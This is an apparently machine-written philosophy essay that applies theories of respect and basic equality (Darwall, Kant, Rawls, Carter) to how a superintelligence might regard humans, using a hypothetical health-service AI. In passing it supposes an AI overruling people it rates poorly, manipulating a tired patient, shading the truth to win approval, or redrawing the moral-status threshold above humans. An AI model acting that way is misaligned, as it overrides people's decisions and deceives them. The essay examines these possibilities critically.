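# Recognition respect and appraisal respect between humans and a superintelligence

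## Darwall's two kinds of respect

The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect in "Two Kinds of Respect" (*Ethics*, 1977). Recognition respect for someone means giving a fact about them, such as that they are a person, its proper weight in deciding how to act. Appraisal respect means thinking well of them for their merits. Philosophers have argued over the details since, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Respect" (2003), they still widely regard the distinction as the fundamental one in the field.

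The distinction bears on how a superintelligence, an artificial mind far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task, might regard humans. Such a mind might correctly judge that people reason and choose badly compared with itself. Darwall's distinction suggests that it could still respect them, by giving them full recognition respect but little appraisal respect. Whether this would work, and whether it would leave humans in a position worth having, depends on what each attitude involves.

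Darwall began from a difficulty in ordinary moral talk. Many moral philosophers hold that we owe respect to every person. Yet we also think that people earn respect, and that they forfeit it by lying or cheating. "How could respect be something which is due to all persons?", he asked, in a passage that Lingle, in *Rethinking Respect*, quotes at the outset. He did not think that the moralist was asking us to stop grading one another. His solution was that the one word names two attitudes. Everybody has a claim to the same recognition respect, while people deserve appraisal respect in different amounts, and so the two beliefs do not collide. (Lingle's own complaint is that this leaves it a mystery why both attitudes count as respect at all.)

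### Recognition respect

Darwall defined recognition respect as "a disposition to weigh appropriately some feature or fact in one's deliberations". We can give it to laws, dangerous things, other people's feelings, social institutions, nature, the holders of an office, and persons simply as persons. Lueck, in *Contempt, Respect, and Recognition*, illustrates it with a judge at a criminal trial. Because he is the judge, others in the courtroom may not ignore him, insult him, interrupt him or try to bribe him. Similarly, an operagoer who respects the performers will not take a phone call during the aria or climb on stage to sing along.

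Recognition respect includes accepting limits on how one may act. A defendant who knows that the man on the bench is a judge but bribes him lacks this respect, because he gives that fact the wrong weight in deciding what to do.

Recognition respect for persons means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. The classic source for this idea is the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we may never use a human being, even a vicious one, merely as a means. As an example of the concrete prohibitions Kant had in mind, Lueck cites his condemnation of punishments such as quartering a man or having dogs tear him apart, which Kant thought dishonoured humanity itself, however bad the criminal.

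Recognition respect for persons has no degrees. According to Lueck, either I take someone's being a person appropriately into account or I do not. People can fall short of this respect by different amounts, so a man who enslaves a woman disrespects her more than a man who interrupts her. But both men owe her the same respect because, on the usual view, no adult is better at being a person than another.

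### Appraisal respect

Appraisal respect has a narrower range than recognition respect, since only people and their qualities can be its objects. Darwall writes that it "consists in a positive appraisal of a person, or his qualities". Pelser (2023) adds that how much of it someone deserves depends on the comparative value of her excellences. Appraisal respect is also narrower than general admiration. Dillon (2005) explains in *Respect* that any feature people value can earn someone esteem, whereas appraisal respect concerns the moral quality of someone's character. A man may be esteemed for his memory or his tenor voice, but neither earns him appraisal respect in this strict sense.

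Appraisal respect comes in degrees, and Lueck gives an example from teaching. A student safely on track for an A tells her professor that he forgot to deduct a point from her exam, and he respects her honesty. A second student, on the border between passing and failing, tells him the same thing about her own exam. He respects her honesty more, since losing the point might make her fail the course.

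The professor need not now do anything in particular. Darwall held that one can have appraisal respect for someone without any definite idea of the conduct her merits call for, because the attitude is simply the favourable judgment. Appraisals can still give people reasons to act. Humphries (2021) takes the case of rating a footballer an excellent left-back (a case of esteem, on Dillon's stricter usage). Spectators then have reason to applaud his play, and team-mates have reason to rely on him down the left flank. But the rating gives no guidance on matters outside football, such as whether anyone may read his letters.

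A person can show someone one kind of respect without the other. For example, an office manager thinks one of his clerks is lazy and has caught him lying about his hours. The manager has very little appraisal respect for him, but shows him recognition respect by hearing his side before disciplining him, keeping the matter private and staying out of his personal affairs. Another clerk is the most honest and conscientious person the manager has ever worked with, and he tells everyone so. But he also puts her down for weekend shifts without asking, because he knows she will turn up. If anything, his high appraisal of her makes it easier for him to treat her time as his own, which is a failure of recognition respect.

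### Other ways of dividing the ground

Other philosophers have classified respect differently, and two of their schemes reveal an ambiguity in "recognition". In 1975, Joel Feinberg distinguished three concepts of respect. *Respekt* is the watchful, slightly fearful attitude that a woodworker should have towards power tools. *Observantia* is its moral counterpart, in which we treat its object as having a rightful claim on our conduct. *Reverentia* is the awe we feel, whether we want to or not, before something sublime. In 1980, Stephen Hudson proposed four kinds. Evaluative respect is the kind a scholar earns from her colleagues. Obstacle respect is what a tennis player has for an opponent's strong backhand. Directive respect means complying with things like rules, agreements and rights claims. Institutional respect is shown by acts such as rising when a judge enters. Hudson concluded that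 respect for persons was some combination of these four rather than a separate kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places most of these kinds of respect under Darwall's two headings. Hudson's evaluative respect is close to appraisal respect, and one could analyse his other three kinds, along with *respekt* and *observantia*, as forms of recognition respect. *Reverentia* fits badly under either heading, which some critics count against Darwall.

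Recognition respect in the broad sense includes wariness. Lueck mentions a basketball player who respects a rival's jump shot and guards him closely only because he wants to win. A superintelligence might give humans a great deal of this kind of consideration. If people could switch it off or take it to court, it would have strong reason to weigh facts about them carefully, but that would not amount to respect for them as persons. To give humans full recognition, a superior mind would have to recognize them morally, which means treating the fact that someone is a person as a limit on what it may do to her, even when she has no power to make trouble.

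Hudson's scheme also limits Lueck's claim about degrees. Hudson thought that only directive respect was all-or-nothing, and that obstacle and institutional respect came in degrees. If he was right, respect for persons as such does not come in degrees, but other attitudes in Darwall's category may.

Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect* (2019), accepts that Darwall's distinction is basically correct but would rename appraisal respect "hierarchical" and recognition respect "egalitarian". He argues that Darwall's labels make appraisal sound like the opposite of recognition, when one has to recognise a difference in power or merit before one can appreciate it. He instead contrasts recognising a difference with recognising an equality. He also thinks that hierarchical respect comes first, and he supports this with a history. The Greek *aidos* meant shame, and also reverence towards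 parents, leaders and laws. Medieval Christians thought all people equal because all stood equally far below God. Kant then placed the superior thing inside the person, in the freedom of the will, which ranks above desire and inclination and commands respect. On this reading, equal respect is still respect for something higher, which every person has.

The history is suggestive, and it explains how an idea so closely tied to rank could become an idea about equality. But using it to replace Darwall's terms has a drawback. Mordacci's hierarchical respect covers bodily strength, cleverness, social rank and political power as well as virtue, and people show it through deference and sometimes submission. Darwall's appraisal respect is a judgment of character and implies no submission. A superintelligence would outrank humans in cleverness and perhaps in power. Whether it would also outrank them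 in character is a separate question, which is hard to ask in a vocabulary that groups all these qualities together.

### Mara's refusal

Suppose that a superintelligence runs a city's health service, where it allocates beds, schedules surgeons and advises patients. It correctly forecasts that an operation would relieve a condition that Mara, a resident, has. It explains this to her, and she understands but refuses the operation. Her choice doesn't affect anyone else's health. Suppose also that she reasons badly about it, relying heavily on what happened to a cousin years ago, and that the system rates her reasoning as poor.

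Nothing in Darwall's account requires the system to raise that rating. Lingle notes that we cannot respect someone's character without thinking highly of it, but that we can respect a decision while thinking it a poor one, normally just by not interfering. Here that would mean that the system does not sedate Mara, lie to her about the risks or hold back her other treatment until she gives in. It could go on believing that she has made a mistake, and could tell her so. (Some theorists think that respect for people includes protecting them from their own self-harming decisions, so what full recognition would demand in a case like Mara's is itself in dispute.)

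According to the compatibility claim, a superintelligence could, without contradiction, give every human the full recognition respect that persons are due while correctly rating human merits far below its own. The argument is that recognition respect limits how Mara may be treated because she is a person, while appraisal respect grades how well she does things. *Morality and our self-concept* says that among humans, too, a person deserves fair treatment because he is a person, whatever his abilities or moral character.

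Low appraisal can even involve recognition. Lueck reports an argument by the philosophers Michelle Mason and Alexandra Couto about contempt for serious wrongdoers. When we despise a financial adviser who cheated an elderly couple out of their savings, we treat him as someone who could have understood their claims on him and acted accordingly. If we thought him incapable of that, contempt would make no sense. The argument is persuasive for the swindler, but it hardly applies to Mara, who has wronged nobody. The system has a low view of her competence, which can easily lead to what the British philosopher P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude, in which one sees a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

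The two attitudes may not stay together in practice, even if they don't contradict each other. Lueck cites psychologists who describe contempt as a cool emotion that leads people to treat its target with less empathy and consideration, so in humans at least, a low rating tends to affect conduct. An artificial mind might not share this tendency, but nobody can assume that it wouldn't. The compatibility claim also has a logical weakness. Kant grounded respect for persons in their rational and autonomous wills. If the superintelligence has far more of the capacity that makes Mara a person, a low rating of her reasoning comes close to a low rating of what entitles her to recognition. The claim needs some account of why differences in that capacity don't affect what she is owed.

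Even if such an account shows that the two attitudes can coexist, it leaves open whether human status would survive their coexistence. "Status" here can mean moral standing or social status. Moral standing is a being's place in morality, meaning what others owe it and what claims it can make. Social status is a person's place relative to others in a society's relations of power, authority and regard. For much of history people did not distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "dignity" once meant the elevated position of aristocrats and high officeholders, which most people lacked by definition, and that Kant broke with this by ascribing dignity to every person. His view still allows for differences in rank. Judges and presidents receive forms of deference that other citizens do not, but Kant held that all of them have the same moral worth.

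Darwall later came to think that recognition respect involved more than he had first described. He recalled that the kind he had in mind in the 1970s was the "give me my propers" of Aretha Franklin's song "Respect". His later account centred on the standpoint from which one person makes demands of another and, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, holds the other accountable for meeting them. On the 1977 account, by contrast, Mara could have full recognition respect and no say in anything beyond her own treatment. The system could scrupulously honour her refusal and still decide, without consulting her or anyone else in the city, which hospitals to close and which illnesses to fund.

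Children already live with full moral standing and very little social status. A seven-year-old's parents may not use her as a mere means to their ends, but adults decide where she lives, what she studies and whether she has an operation. Most people accept this because she will grow up.

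## What a superior mind would rate, and how low the rating would be

Parents can think a seven-year-old has poor judgment without thinking badly of her character. If she admits breaking a window when she could have blamed her brother, they may think very well of her. Similarly, a superintelligence could rate humans far below itself in one way without rating them low in others.

### Three ways of being inferior

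A person may be inferior to another in capability, skill or character. She may remember less, reason more slowly or foresee less. She may be worse at a particular pursuit, such as surgery or tennis. Or she may be crueller, say, or less honest. Someone who is inferior in one of these ways is often not inferior in the others. For example, a surgeon may have a poorer memory than her colleague and still operate better than he does, while he is the kinder of the two. Humans would by definition be less capable than a superintelligence, and they would probably be less skilled at most pursuits that depend on thinking. The definition does not specify how their characters would compare.

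Appraisal respect, in Darwall's sense, is a response to someone's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it can also respond to other characteristics that bear on someone's moral quality as an agent, but a slow memory hardly seems to be one of those. Skill in a pursuit earns appraisal respect only when people think that excelling at it depends on features of character. A tennis player could earn it by staying patient through a long match, but not by being tall. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes up Darwall's example of a player who plays superbly but breaks the code of conduct. She may lose people's respect as a tennis player, though they still respect particular things about her game. So a gap in intelligence does not by itself imply low appraisal respect.

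A being with far better judgment than ours might also have a better character, since good character seems to depend partly on good judgment. Aristotle thought that nobody could be fully virtuous without practical wisdom, and a kind man who gives his sick neighbour the wrong pills has not done well by her. But this doesn't make the moral gap as wide as the intellectual one. We think worse of the man if he didn't bother to read the label, but not if he read it carefully and the pharmacist had printed it wrongly, even though a superintelligence might have spotted the error.

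A superintelligence might still have a low opinion of human character, and it might be right. People lie and are often cruel. But it would have to learn this from their behavior, and its opinion would vary from person to person.

Many low ratings would also have no consequences, just as one can think highly of a stamp collector, in an example from *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), while caring nothing about stamps. A superintelligence could consider human mental arithmetic hopeless and never act on that opinion. (Its rating of people's judgment is more dangerous, since it might use that as a reason to overrule them.)

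### Kant's upright common man

Someone of high rank can respect a person far below him. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant quotes the French writer Fontenelle: "I bow before a great man, but my mind does not bow." Kant adds that when he meets a humble, plain man who is more upright than he is, "my mind bows whether I choose it or not", even if he holds his head high to remind the man of their difference in rank. He contrasts this with our response to someone's humour, courage, strength or power, which can inspire love, fear or admiration without any inner respect.

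Kant explains his response by saying that the plain man's conduct shows him a moral law that applies to him as well. It also proves that a person can obey this law, because the man does. When Kant compares his own conduct with the law, his self-conceit collapses. Strictly speaking, Kant respects the law that the man exemplifies.

The passage readily applies to a being that is cleverer than the plain man but no more upright. Suppose a superintelligence slightly distorts the truth to get a project approved, then sees a hospital cleaner report her own mistake even though she knows she may lose her job. Its intelligence no more excuses it from respecting her than Kant's social rank excused him from respecting the plain man.

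If the superintelligence is also morally better than the cleaner, the case is harder. Kant says that his respect would remain even if he were equally upright, but his reasons depend on human imperfection. He holds that all human goodness is defective and that he knows his own faults better than the other man's, so the other man appears to him in a more favourable light. A superintelligence might have no comparable faults. It might also know the cleaner's faults better than she does, if it had access to her messages and bank account.

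Kant also thought that a supreme being, or any being without sensibility, could not feel respect. The feeling requires inclinations that pull against duty, because the moral law humbles these. A machine with a perfect will and no temptations would have no such inclinations, so on his account it could not feel respect either.

But the machine could still judge the cleaner favourably. Kant says that the feeling of respect motivates us to do our duty and that we do not use it to estimate the worth of actions. A machine without the feeling could therefore see that she had made a sacrifice to do the right thing, and think well of her for it. On Darwall's account, appraisal respect requires only that favourable judgment, so the machine could have it for her without being humbled.

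Kant's distinction between virtue and holiness gives the machine a further reason to think well of the cleaner. Virtue is a moral disposition that has to struggle, and he thought it the best condition humans could reliably achieve. A holy will has no contrary desires to overcome, so a machine with such a will would never have had to struggle as she did. This doesn't make her its equal, since Kant treats holiness as an ideal that creatures can approach but never reach. He also distrusted people who congratulated themselves on their noble deeds when they had only done their duty.

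He says great ability can also earn respect, because we can't tell how much of it is a gift and how much comes from hard work, and we tend to assume it comes from work. A superintelligence might be able to tell. It might find that a celebrated pianist owed most of her success to a good ear, while a mediocre one had practised twice as hard, and have more appraisal respect for the mediocre pianist.

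### What the rating compares people with

How low a rating is also depends on the standard of comparison. In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit treat esteem as comparative, so how much someone gets depends on how she performs relative to others. If so, a much better performer could lower the esteem everyone else receives, even if nobody got worse. Whether that happens depends on whom people include in the comparison. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, but players still esteem grandmasters because they compare them with other people.

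Lueck's examples of moral respect include our respect for someone who keeps a promise at unforeseen expense to herself. Suppose Ilse, a joiner, promises a school forty oak desks by September at a fixed price. In June the price of oak doubles, which a superintelligence would have foreseen but Ilse did not. She could walk away, since the school can't afford to sue her, but she sells her van to pay for the wood and delivers the desks on time.

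If a superintelligence ranked Ilse against all minds, she would do badly. Her foresight would be near the bottom, and even her reliability might look poor next to a machine that has never broken a promise. Her rank for honesty would then fall whenever somebody built a more reliable machine, which is strange, because nothing about her would have changed.

A fixed standard avoids this problem. If the standard is keeping one's word even when breaking it would be to one's advantage, Ilse meets it in full, regardless of other minds' records. But her rating depends on where the rater sets the standard. If honesty also requires checking the risks before making a promise, she falls short. If the standard is Kant's holiness, every human falls short, and so does any machine that is ever tempted.

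The superintelligence could also judge Ilse by what is possible for a being of her kind, and by that standard she does extremely well. She couldn't foresee the cost when she gave her word, and she needed the van. A being with nearly perfect foresight would rarely face this test, because it would have allowed for the price of oak before promising anything. But this standard can be condescending. Calling Ilse "honest, for a human" sounds like praising a child's drawing because you don't expect much of it.

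For appraisal respect, the best approach is probably to settle what counts as honesty and then consider how hard it was for this person to be honest. The professor judged the two students who pointed out his marking errors this way. By this measure Ilse rates highly, and her limited foresight counts in her favour because it is part of why the promise was so hard for her to keep. The superintelligence can rate her honesty as excellent even if it thinks her planning was terrible.

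### When a low rating is contempt

Kant wrote that to hold others in contempt is to deny them the respect owed to human beings in general, and that this is "in every case contrary to duty", even when the other person is vicious. According to Lueck, Kant accepted that it may be very hard not to think that such a person has forfeited respect, but held that expressing the thought is always wrong. Kant also counted it as contempt to censure people's intellectual errors too severely by calling them absurdities or poor judgment. A superintelligence that spoke to Mara in this way about her refusal of the operation would break his rule, even if it had assessed her reasoning accurately.

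In *Contempt as a Moral Attitude*, Mason (2003) argues against the Kantian objection that some forms of contempt are justified. Mason describes contempt as a lasting attitude of seeing someone as low because he has fallen short of an ideal of how people should treat one another. Her main example is Camille in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le mépris*, who slowly withdraws from her husband Paul after realising that he is letting a film producer pursue her, perhaps to help his own career.

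The philosopher Macalester Bell gives a similar account in *Hard Feelings* (2013). According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, she holds that contempt is directed at whole persons rather than at single acts or traits. It is dismissive, it treats the other person as inferior by comparison, and it leads people to withdraw. Tessman, in a review of the book, reports that Bell agrees with Mason that contempt withholds only appraisal respect. On this view, Camille can despise Paul and still think it would be wrong to open his letters.

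Mason's account would rule out despising Ilse for failing to predict the price of oak, because no reasonable ideal of how people should treat one another requires them to forecast the timber market. Bell's would go further. She defends contempt mainly as a response to what she calls the vices of superiority, and a superintelligence that despised people for being slow would seem to have one of those vices. (Tessman is not persuaded that contempt is the right response to them.)

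People do feel contempt for mere incompetence, however. The Blog of the APA's *Everyday Contempt* (2024) describes how footballers despise a team-mate who lets the team down, without condemning his character overall. They judge him by the standards of their shared game, and their message to him is "Step it up or shut up". A superintelligence working with human mathematicians might come to see them this way. But the mathematicians couldn't meet its standards however hard they tried, so their only option would be to stop contributing.

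Lueck argues that contempt must be more than low appraisal respect. There is plainly nothing wrong with thinking that your flatmate is a slob. If contempt were only a low opinion of someone, we could decide just as easily whether it is permissible, but we can't. This argument doesn't quite defeat Mason and Bell, because contempt as they describe it includes a low view of the whole person and a withdrawal from him, and whether we may treat people like that is also a hard question.

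Lueck also rejects Kant's view, because we can despise a swindler while holding him responsible as a person. He turns to the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who thinks people can maintain a good relation to themselves only if others affirm them. In Darwall's recognition respect, I notice that someone is a judge and act accordingly, whereas Honneth thinks recognition partly creates what it recognises. According to Lueck, someone who dismisses another person's mistakes as absurdities refuses to recognise her as a person with something to contribute when people deliberate together. He finds the same contempt in American arguments about "makers" and "takers", where people who receive government assistance supposedly have no standing to make claims about economic justice.

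Lueck's account is more useful than Mason's for a superintelligence, which could deny people recognition without blaming them for anything. Suppose the health system stops reading patients' comments on its plans because the comments have never improved its forecasts. Mason would find no contempt here, since the system doesn't think the patients have fallen short of any ideal, but Lueck could find contempt in the denial of recognition.

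His account also has a difficulty. If the comments really are useless for forecasting, the system is right about them, and Lueck himself accepts that people have no automatic claim to have their talents valued. But Honneth distinguishes valuing someone's talents from recognising her as someone who can make and defend claims, and that recognition doesn't depend on how intelligent she is. A patient who writes that the nearest maternity ward is now two hours away may add nothing to the forecast, but she is also making a claim about what the health service owes her. The system gives her comment a low rating if it reads it and decides that it contains no new information, but it treats her with contempt if it leaves the comment unread because a human wrote it.

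## How standing can be equal when abilities are not

The patient who wrote about the maternity ward could make a claim on the health service because she can reason, use language and understand what people owe one another. A superintelligence could do all of this far better. If these abilities give her moral standing, a being with much greater abilities might seem to have higher standing.

Philosophers have long worried about a smaller version of this problem, because humans also differ in how well they reason. "Basic equality" is the view that people have the same moral standing despite such differences. *The Basis of Equality* defines equals as having the same status, neither superior nor inferior. In *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* (2022), the political philosopher Ian Carter divides basic equality into two parts. The first is that people are equal in some feature that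 one can describe, though it is difficult to find that feature. The second is that this equality gives others reason to treat them as equals.

### Williams's dilemma

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), points out that the statement "people are equal" tends to be either false or trivial. If it means that people are equally skilful, intelligent, strong or virtuous, it is false. If it means only that they are equally human, it is true but doesn't seem to tell us much about how to treat them.

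Equal standing could rest on an ability that matters morally and that everyone has to the same degree. The traditional candidate is the capacity for moral worth, but Williams doubts that any capacities are purely moral. People need intelligence, sympathy and resolve to live well, but they use the same capacities to run businesses and win arguments, and some people plainly have more of them than others. Yet many people find it outrageous that the highest moral worth should depend on gifts people have by luck, especially since those gifts are as useful for vice as for virtue.

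Kant came to share this reaction. Richard Arneson, in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999), quotes a passage in which Kant recalls that he once thought only the pursuit of knowledge gave humanity its honour, and that he despised "the know-nothing rabble" until Rousseau corrected him. In Kant's mature theory, we owe a person respect because she can will freely as a rational agent. This capacity is not empirical, so no test could show that one person has more of it than another. Williams compares this to the Christian belief that we owe everybody respect as equally children of God.

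Williams thinks Kant gives up too much to reach this conclusion. Treating someone as a moral agent mainly means holding him responsible for his actions. We judge how responsible he was from facts about him, such as whether he was delirious or only fourteen, and responsibility comes in degrees. So if moral agency is something we can observe, people have it unequally. If we can't observe it, it has little to do with how we actually hold people responsible, and few people now believe in such a capacity.

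A superintelligence would make this dilemma harder to escape. Williams observes that people who discriminate by race seldom give skin colour itself as their reason. They claim that the people they mistreat are stupid or irresponsible, which would at least be the right kind of reason if it were true. We can answer that their claim is false, but we could not give that answer to a superintelligence that ranked itself above humans in intelligence, because its ranking would be correct.

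Humans also could not demand better treatment from a machine merely because of their species, by the same reasoning that Arneson applies to aliens. He imagines that we meet aliens who look like green slime but turn out to be capable of rational, autonomous action. He argues that we would have to include them in our moral principles even though they belong to another species.

### Rawls's range property

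In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed an observable feature that is shared equally by everyone who has it. In his example, some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, meaning a yes-or-no property that a thing has by falling anywhere within a set range.

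For Rawls, the relevant range property was moral personality, which consists of a capacity for a conception of one's own good and a capacity for a sense of justice. Anyone who has both to at least a minimum degree is entitled to equal justice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we could score these capacities on a single scale and that the minimum for moral personality is 30. Mara, who refused the operation, scores 45, her surgeon scores 70, and the superintelligence scores 10,000. All three score above 30, so all three are equally moral persons. A dog that scores 10 is not a moral person, although people may owe it other things.

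We often use range properties. Someone who barely passes a driving test, for example, gets the same licence as someone who passes without a fault. According to Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, philosophers widely agree that a range property is one of the most promising ways to explain how people with unequal abilities can be moral equals. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, goes further and argues that only an empirical property, such as a range property, could ground equal status, which rules out Kant's non-empirical will.

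But we have a reason to ignore differences between drivers who pass the test. The licence is meant to keep dangerous drivers off the road, and anyone who passes is safe enough. A racing team also needs speed, so it looks at lap times when it hires a driver. Rawls needs a similar reason for ignoring differences between persons.

Carter's *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) raised two objections along these lines, which Christopher Bennett sets out in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect* (2018). The first is that Rawls hasn't explained why the threshold matters more than the underlying scale. If rationality is so important that a being without enough of it isn't a person, one would expect more of it to count for more. The second is that people who meet the threshold still differ in rationality. Mara and the surgeon both have enough, but the surgeon has more, and that difference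 still seems relevant to how others should treat them. Rawls therefore needs to explain why we should ignore it.

The second objection becomes more pressing as the gap grows. The difference between 45 and 70 might seem small enough to ignore, but Mara is 35 points above the dog and 9,955 below the superintelligence. A superintelligence that looked only at these distances might wonder why humans attach so much importance to the line at 30.

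Arneson gives an example of how the scale can matter again after everyone has passed the threshold. The philosopher Jeff McMahan had suggested that justice should compensate people for misfortune, measured by how far a person's life falls short of the best her native capacities made possible. Arneson imagines three young adults. One is poor, with little intelligence or charm. Another is poor but has plenty of both. The third is rich and was extraordinarily gifted until an accident reduced her intelligence and charm to ordinary levels. She can still look forward to a good life, but she has fallen furthest. Under McMahan's principle, she is therefore the most unfortunate, and the other two should be taxed to help her. Arneson calls this result "crazy, or at least highly counterintuitive". If a superintelligence had well-being, and it fell from 10,000 to 5,000, the same principle could give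 the superintelligence a stronger claim to help than any human in the city.

### Arneson's doubts

Arneson compares the range property view to a moral theory based on height. Someone could consistently think that taller is better and that everybody over six feet is a first-class citizen, but he should explain why a person who is seven feet tall doesn't rank higher than one who is barely over six feet. Rawls's capacities raise the same question. A sense of justice involves a steady disposition to be fair and some ability to work out what fairness requires. People have different amounts of both, and Arneson thinks it looks hopeless to find a level above which the differences stop mattering. He notes that Rawls never tried to say where that level was.

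One can soften the threshold with a grey area, in which beings just above or below the threshold have no definite status. Arneson accepts this but thinks the position of the grey area would still be arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes a similar worry, raised by many philosophers, about giving one being moral status while denying it to another with only slightly less of the same capacity.

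Among humans, this worry mainly concerns people who might fall near the threshold, such as those with severe cognitive impairments. If a superintelligence chose the threshold, the worry would concern everyone. It could raise the minimum from 30, which Mara passes, to 500, which no human passes. To object, humans would need to explain what is special about 30. The superintelligence might also keep the minimum at 30 and add a second, much higher threshold for a higher class of persons.

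The most promising explanation is that something new appears at the threshold. Arneson considers a Kantian version of this idea, on which a being that can set ends for itself does not have less of this freedom because other beings can set more sophisticated ones. Mara can decide what she wants from her life and refuse an operation on that basis. The superintelligence may have plans that she couldn't follow, but her plans are just as much her own. This makes the threshold a difference in kind, as it should be. However, a being can understand more or less of what its ends involve, and the superintelligence would understand both its own ends and Mara's much better than she does. The defender has to insist that this understanding affects how well a being uses its freedom, not how much freedom it has.

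Another approach is to find a yes-or-no property that doesn't depend on anything that comes in degrees. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that persons are distinguished by their second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A smoker has one if he wants to act on his wish to quit rather than on his craving. Arneson objects that such a desire could be trivial. He imagines a deer that, when in heat, feels a passing revulsion at its usual desire to graze. It has a second-order volition of a sort, but nobody would call it a person and the deer next to it a mere animal. He also imagines aliens who reason carefully and nearly always do what they judge best, so they never have to take sides among their desires. He would count them as persons, although they have no second-order volitions. (A well-designed machine might be like this.)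 Lipshitz writes in *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality* that sceptics about this approach instead want a morally significant property that could vary among humans but does not.

Arneson calls the general difficulty the Singer Problem, after the philosopher Peter Singer. People justify ranking humans above dogs by pointing to humans' greater mental capacities, but the same argument seems to justify ranking some humans above others, and a superintelligence above every human.

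Some moral theories, including Singer's own, avoid the Singer Problem. Singer holds that equally strong interests count equally, whoever has them, so a rat's toothache matters as much as an equally painful toothache in a child. A superintelligence that accepted this would have to give Mara's pain the same weight as any equal pain of its own, however badly she reasons. But Arneson notices that this view can still lead to elitism. Singer allows that a child's interest in learning arithmetic is worth more than anything a rat can aim at, and a creative genius presumably has richer interests than an average person. A superintelligence might then claim that its interest in finishing some project no human could understand was worth more than a child's interest in arithmetic. Whether it would be right depends on what makes an interest valuable. If only the amount of pleasure matters, the project's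 difficulty gives it no extra weight.

The philosopher David Gauthier doesn't have to explain why everyone is equal, because his theory doesn't require them to be. He thinks moral rules are restrictions that self-interested agents accept because they gain by doing so. Arneson points out that beings with no credible threats or offers to make would get little or no consideration under such rules. If humans had nothing that a superintelligence wanted, it would have no reason on this theory to consider them at all.

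Arneson had doubts about the range property view, but Floris lists a later paper of his, from 2015, among the prominent attempts to defend it. *The Problem of Basic Equality* (2024) argues that attempts to turn a scale into a yes-or-no property must fail, and that their defenders have confused two different properties of this sort.

### Opacity respect

Carter's solution is to keep Rawls's range property and explain it through an idea of respect. He thinks that to respect a person is to treat her as "opaque", attending only to her outward features as an agent. This is now called opacity respect.

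In Mara's case, the health system would first check that she has the minimum capacities of a moral person. This means looking at her abilities, since it needs some evidence of whether she can reason or judge what is good for her. Suppose it finds that she can.

The system then stops evaluating the capacities that make someone a person, including rational thought, evaluative judgment and awareness of one's place in the world. Carter calls this "evaluative abstinence". The system responds to what Mara presents to the world, which here is a refusal, without investigating whether she is a 45 or a 70.

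The system may learn Mara's score anyway. Carter allows for this, because people can't choose to forget what they know. He asks only that when we notice differences in ability, we "refuse to let such perceptions count" among our reasons for treating people as we do. The system can therefore believe that Mara reasons badly, as long as that belief plays no part in its decision to accept her refusal.

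Bennett compares this to the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason to disregard other reasons. If Bennett has authority over his daughter and tells her to do the dishes, his instruction gives her a reason to disregard television and homework rather than weigh them against it. Bennett also compares opacity respect to tact. A tactful guest may notice that his host's marriage is in trouble, but he talks to her as though he hadn't.

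This answers both of Carter's objections to Rawls. The threshold matters because it marks who is owed this kind of distance, and differences on the scale do not count because acting on them would be disrespectful. Carter adds in his 2021 paper that we can focus on the range property without denying that these differences exist. He thinks societies construct people's moral or political status and ought to base it on the range property, not directly on the scale beneath.

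Opacity respect would therefore remove the weakness in the compatibility claim, which was that Mara's standing seemed to depend on the same capacity that the system rates as poor. If Carter is right, the system can judge the capacity gap accurately and still have a reason not to act on that judgment, so it doesn't need to show that the gap is small or unimportant.

But the system also needs a reason to adopt opacity respect. Bennett assumes that people relating to one another as equals is valuable, and argues that they can't do so if they are always inspecting one another's capacities. That is plausible for neighbours and colleagues. A superintelligence might agree that this is how equals treat each other, but ask why it should relate to humans as an equal.

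Bennett has a partial answer for public services. A democratic state represents the people as a whole, so it damages relations among all citizens if it inspects the capacities of some and treats them accordingly. A superintelligence that ran the health service would be acting for the state, so it would have this reason to ignore the difference between Mara and her surgeon. However, it could ignore that difference and still look down on both of them, just as a kennel owner can give every dog the same dinner. To treat Mara as its own equal, it would also have to ignore the gap between 45 and 10,000, which relations among citizens don't require.

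### A mind that sees people in detail

Ignorance makes opacity respect easier for humans. A clerk who renews passports doesn't know who in the queue reasons best, so he has no such judgment to set aside. A superintelligence might be able to tell from a few messages how well each person reasons, what they will forget and which arguments will sway them. It would have to set aside far more than the clerk does, and do so all the time.

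It isn't always clear which uses of a person's abilities and weaknesses recognition respect should exclude. Suppose Mara is deciding about an operation, and the system knows she finds percentages confusing, so it tells her that a complication affects three patients in a hundred. This relies on an assessment of her abilities, but it would be silly to call it disrespectful. Suppose instead that the system knows she gives way when she is tired, so it raises the operation again at eleven at night. Bennett's account explains the difference by saying that people who respect each other leave each other room to decide their own contributions, and do not pre-empt or manipulate them. The clearer wording helps Mara make her decision, whereas raising the operation when she is tired is an attempt to get round it.

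Others could test whether the system was excluding what it should by giving it two patient files that were identical except for the estimate of how well the patient reasoned, 45 in one and 70 in the other. If it accepted the refusal from the patient with 70 but kept asking the patient with 45 to reconsider, the estimate would be affecting its conduct. This test would miss some failures, such as a system that ignored the score but responded to a patient's spelling or schooling, which carry much of the same information. Its designers could try to prevent this by having one part of the system check whether a patient meets the minimum and pass only a yes or a no to the part that responds to refusals.

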